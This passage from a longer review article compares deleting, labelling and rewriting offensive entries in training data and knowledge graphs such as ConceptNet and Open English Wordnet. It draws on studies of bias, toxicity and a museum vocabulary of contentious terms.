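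Recent experiments have given conflicting results on whether deletion or rewriting works better, partly because they measure different things. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes small language models trained on a corpus in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences reduced bias significantly and harmed performance slightly. The researchers then deleted the same number of harmless sentences instead, a control that the filtered COMeT experiment lacked. Performance fell just as much, but bias did not. So removing the toxic sentences is what reduced bias, and performance probably fell because the models had less text to train on.

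They also asked a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, to rewrite the toxic sentences. This improved performance slightly but reduced bias surprisingly little. They suggest the larger model may have added its own style and biases to the corpus, which is a serious objection to automatic rewriting.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) got better results from rewriting unsafe text than from deleting it. They measured how often a model complied with harmful requests after further training on harmless maths problems. A model trained on raw web text complied 38.8% of the time, and one trained only on the safest text complied 43.8% of the time. When they added rewritten versions of unsafe passages, with context about the harm, the rate fell to 33.6%.

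They think the model trained only on safe text did worse because it had never learned how to respond to unsafe material. That may be right, but they did not compare that model with one trained on a random subset of the same size. Their test also doesn't measure prejudice, since a model can refuse to help with fraud and still associate lawyers with dishonesty.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, also favour rewriting. Their system writes several milder versions of a hateful statement and picks the one that best combines low toxicity with similarity to the original. When they trained GPT2-XL, an older language model, further on the rewritten statements, its probability of producing at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 0.42 to 0.18. However, they used the same classifier to help choose the rewritten statements and to evaluate the model, so hostility that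 it fails to recognise could have gone undetected in both steps.

All of these experiments used whole sentences or longer passages, which often contain something worth saving, such as the facts in a hateful account of a historical event. But an edge that gives a slur as a synonym for a group has no other content to save.

### A vocabulary that explains offensive terms

Offensive terms are more worth keeping in museum and archive catalogues than in ConceptNet, because old catalogue entries are evidence of how people once described each other. *Don’t Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and colleagues, 2025) presents a vocabulary of 687 such terms in English, German, Dutch, French and Italian. Each entry explains why the term is contentious and suggests how to use or replace it.

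The editors used more than 170 published sources and held 12 sessions with over 60 members of affected communities and their allies. Jewish communities discussed German terms, LGBTQIA+ communities discussed Italian and English ones, and Dutch and French speakers discussed migration and colonial history. Many participants wanted museums to explain the terms instead of masking them, because masking also hides past discrimination and the people who resisted it.

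Working separately in each language allowed the lists to differ. The English list includes a former insult that LGBTQIA+ people have reclaimed. The Italian list omits it because Italian speakers adopted the word more recently and only with a positive meaning.

A detection tool uses the vocabulary to check catalogue records:

1. It splits German and Dutch compound words and reduces every word to its dictionary form.
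2. It looks for exact matches with the vocabulary.
3. It ignores matches that are part of a name, such as a surname.
4. About a quarter of the terms also have harmless uses, such as "race" for a competition. For these, a language model reads the context and decides whether the use is contentious.
5. The tool reports the remaining matches together with the vocabulary's explanations.

To test the tool, 145 people, including heritage professionals and members of the communities, checked more than 3,000 matches. Adding the third and fourth steps raised the share of correct matches from 70% to 87%, but the language model made the tool almost twenty times slower. With another language model that did about as well overall, precision was 97% in French and Italian but only 76% in Dutch, which has many ambiguous terms.

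The researchers did not measure how many contentious passages the tool misses. They found most of their test texts by searching for words in the vocabulary, so the test provided little evidence about terms missing from it.

Europeana, a website for digitised European heritage, has run the tool on 7.9 million records, producing more than 77,000 annotations. If 87% of those are correct, about 10,000 are wrong. That many wrong deletions would be worse than that many wrong warnings, which would annoy readers and might make them trust the tool less but would leave the records intact.

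### Would models use labels on a graph's edges?

Adding a field for usage labels to ConceptNet's edges would be technically easy. The graph by Nesterov and colleagues is designed more carefully, giving the debate about a term its own node, which links to the term, an explanation and suggestions. The node for "slave", for instance, links to "enslaved person" as an alternative.

Most of the terms are linked to matching entries in Wikidata, WordNet or other datasets, so a program can look up a warning that the original dataset lacks. Someone could do the same for ConceptNet by publishing a separate file of warnings for version 5.7, without a new release of the graph.

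The main objection to labels is that software can ignore them, just as ConceptNet's import program ignored Wiktionary's. Retrofitting, the method behind Numberbatch, uses an edge's weight but not a warning label. The standard version of ZSL-KG doesn't use an edge's relation either. A label would affect these programs only if their developers wrote a rule for it, and the simplest rule, giving labelled edges a weight of zero, amounts to deletion.

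A subtler rule would move the slur's vector towards the group's name but leave the name's vector in place. In the earlier one-number example, where the name started at 0 and the slur at -1, the name would stay at 0 and the slur would move to -0.5. The two would still end up closer together than without the edge, and a search for words similar to the group's name could still return the slur, so deletion is probably better for embeddings.

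Language models can learn from labels because the labels are part of the training text. Li and colleagues tested two methods that add a toxicity label to each sentence during training, then prompt the model for non-toxic text. On one test, the methods had toxicity scores of 22.0 and 19.0, compared with 41.4 for a model trained without labels. On another, the labels made little difference, with scores of 28.3 and 30.1 compared with 31.2.

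Maini and colleagues inserted a marker into unsafe passages and steered the model away from text likely to contain it. They also used rewritten text and examples of refusals and moral lessons. The resulting model complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with 20% without the marker. When they introduced the marker only in a later stage of training, compliance was about 30%. A model like COMeT, which reads each relation as part of its input, might learn from a label in a similar way, but nobody appears to have tested this on a common-sense graph.

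### How Open English Wordnet rewrote its entries

For the 2024 edition of Open English Wordnet, McCrae and colleagues rewrote some gendered entries by hand. They took "policeman" out of the synonym set for "police officer" and gave it its own set under "man". They also linked "policewoman" to "woman", which left "police officer" as the neutral term. "Alumnus" and "alumna" are also no longer synonyms of "graduate".

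They added missing counterparts only if people used them. For example, they added "trophy husband" but not a male version of "slovenly woman", since that would have extended a prejudice about women to men.

For definitions that used "he" for people of any gender, they considered several replacements. "He or she" is wordy, usually puts the man first and leaves out non-binary people. Alternating between "he" and "she" could be fair across the whole database, but a reader who sees only one definition wouldn't know that. After discussing the options with the project's contributors, they chose singular "they" for most definitions.

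They added 317 sets of synonyms and changed the definitions or links of more than 400 others. The number of role words that the database explicitly marks as male or female rose from 248 in Princeton WordNet to 1,186. The average definition of a woman's role grew from 8.1 words to 8.7, while the average for men's roles fell from 9.6 to 9.5. But the number of synonym sets for women's roles nearly doubled, so part of the change in average length may come from new entries instead of better definitions.

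McCrae and colleagues measured the database and did not test any model that uses it, so the effect on such models is unknown. The work was also slow because they had to sort 1,092 words by hand. Only 556 were gendered, because a search for words ending in "-man" also finds words like "German".

### The slur and "statesman"

The table applies each remedy to an edge between a group's name and a slur, and to the edge between "politician" and "statesman".

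| Remedy | Slur | "Statesman" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Removes a hateful synonym that few users need | Removes a true and useful association |
| Label | Helps abuse detectors, but other programs may ignore the warning | A "male" label would be accurate, but many programs would ignore it |
| Rewrite | Leaves an empty edge | Keeps the association and adds a counterpart for women |

Rewriting doesn't work for the slur X in (X, Synonym, immigrant) because the edge already links it to its neutral equivalent. Replacing X with "immigrant" gives (immigrant, Synonym, immigrant), which is useless.

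For "statesman", an editor could follow the wordnet's example and link "politician" to both "statesman" and "stateswoman". In the invented four-node example, suppose "stateswoman" is at (1, -1), the mirror image of "statesman". Adding it moves the category's vector from (1, 0.25) to (1, 0), so the woman's and the man's scores become equal. Real vectors are unlikely to cancel exactly, and "stateswoman" is a rarer word that the program might not select as a neighbour.

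Deleting "statesman" would also equalise the scores in that example. But deleting every gender-marked word would remove "congresswoman" and "policewoman" too, and with them some of the graph's few associations between women and these jobs.

### Who decides?

In ConceptNet 5.8, one developer, Robyn Speer, largely decided how to handle offensive entries. One person can decide quickly, but a single English speaker can't judge slurs in dozens of languages. Wiktionary's volunteers cover far more languages, but their labels are inconsistent. They also write those labels for dictionary readers, who may need different warnings from people training a model.

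A classifier can check millions of entries, but someone has to choose which classifier to use. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that one popular tool flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another had flagged as hate speech. The phrase "married to" was among the most frequent matches for a word list they tested. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes a classifier that separates toxic pages from pages that discuss a harmful topic, but most of its false alarms were still pages that reported on harm.

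The people a term describes usually know best how it affects them, but consulting them takes time and money. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues paid some participants €200 to €300 each, and could afford to discuss only certain topics in each language. No community could review all of ConceptNet's edges this way. More realistically, a classifier could find candidate entries, communities could set the rules and check a sample, and developers could apply the results.

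Participants in the museum sessions also pointed out that outsiders had written many of the descriptions and left out what the communities knew about their own history. Deleting, labelling or rewriting entries does not solve this problem. ConceptNet has a similar gap for groups with few edges, and those groups would have to help fill it.
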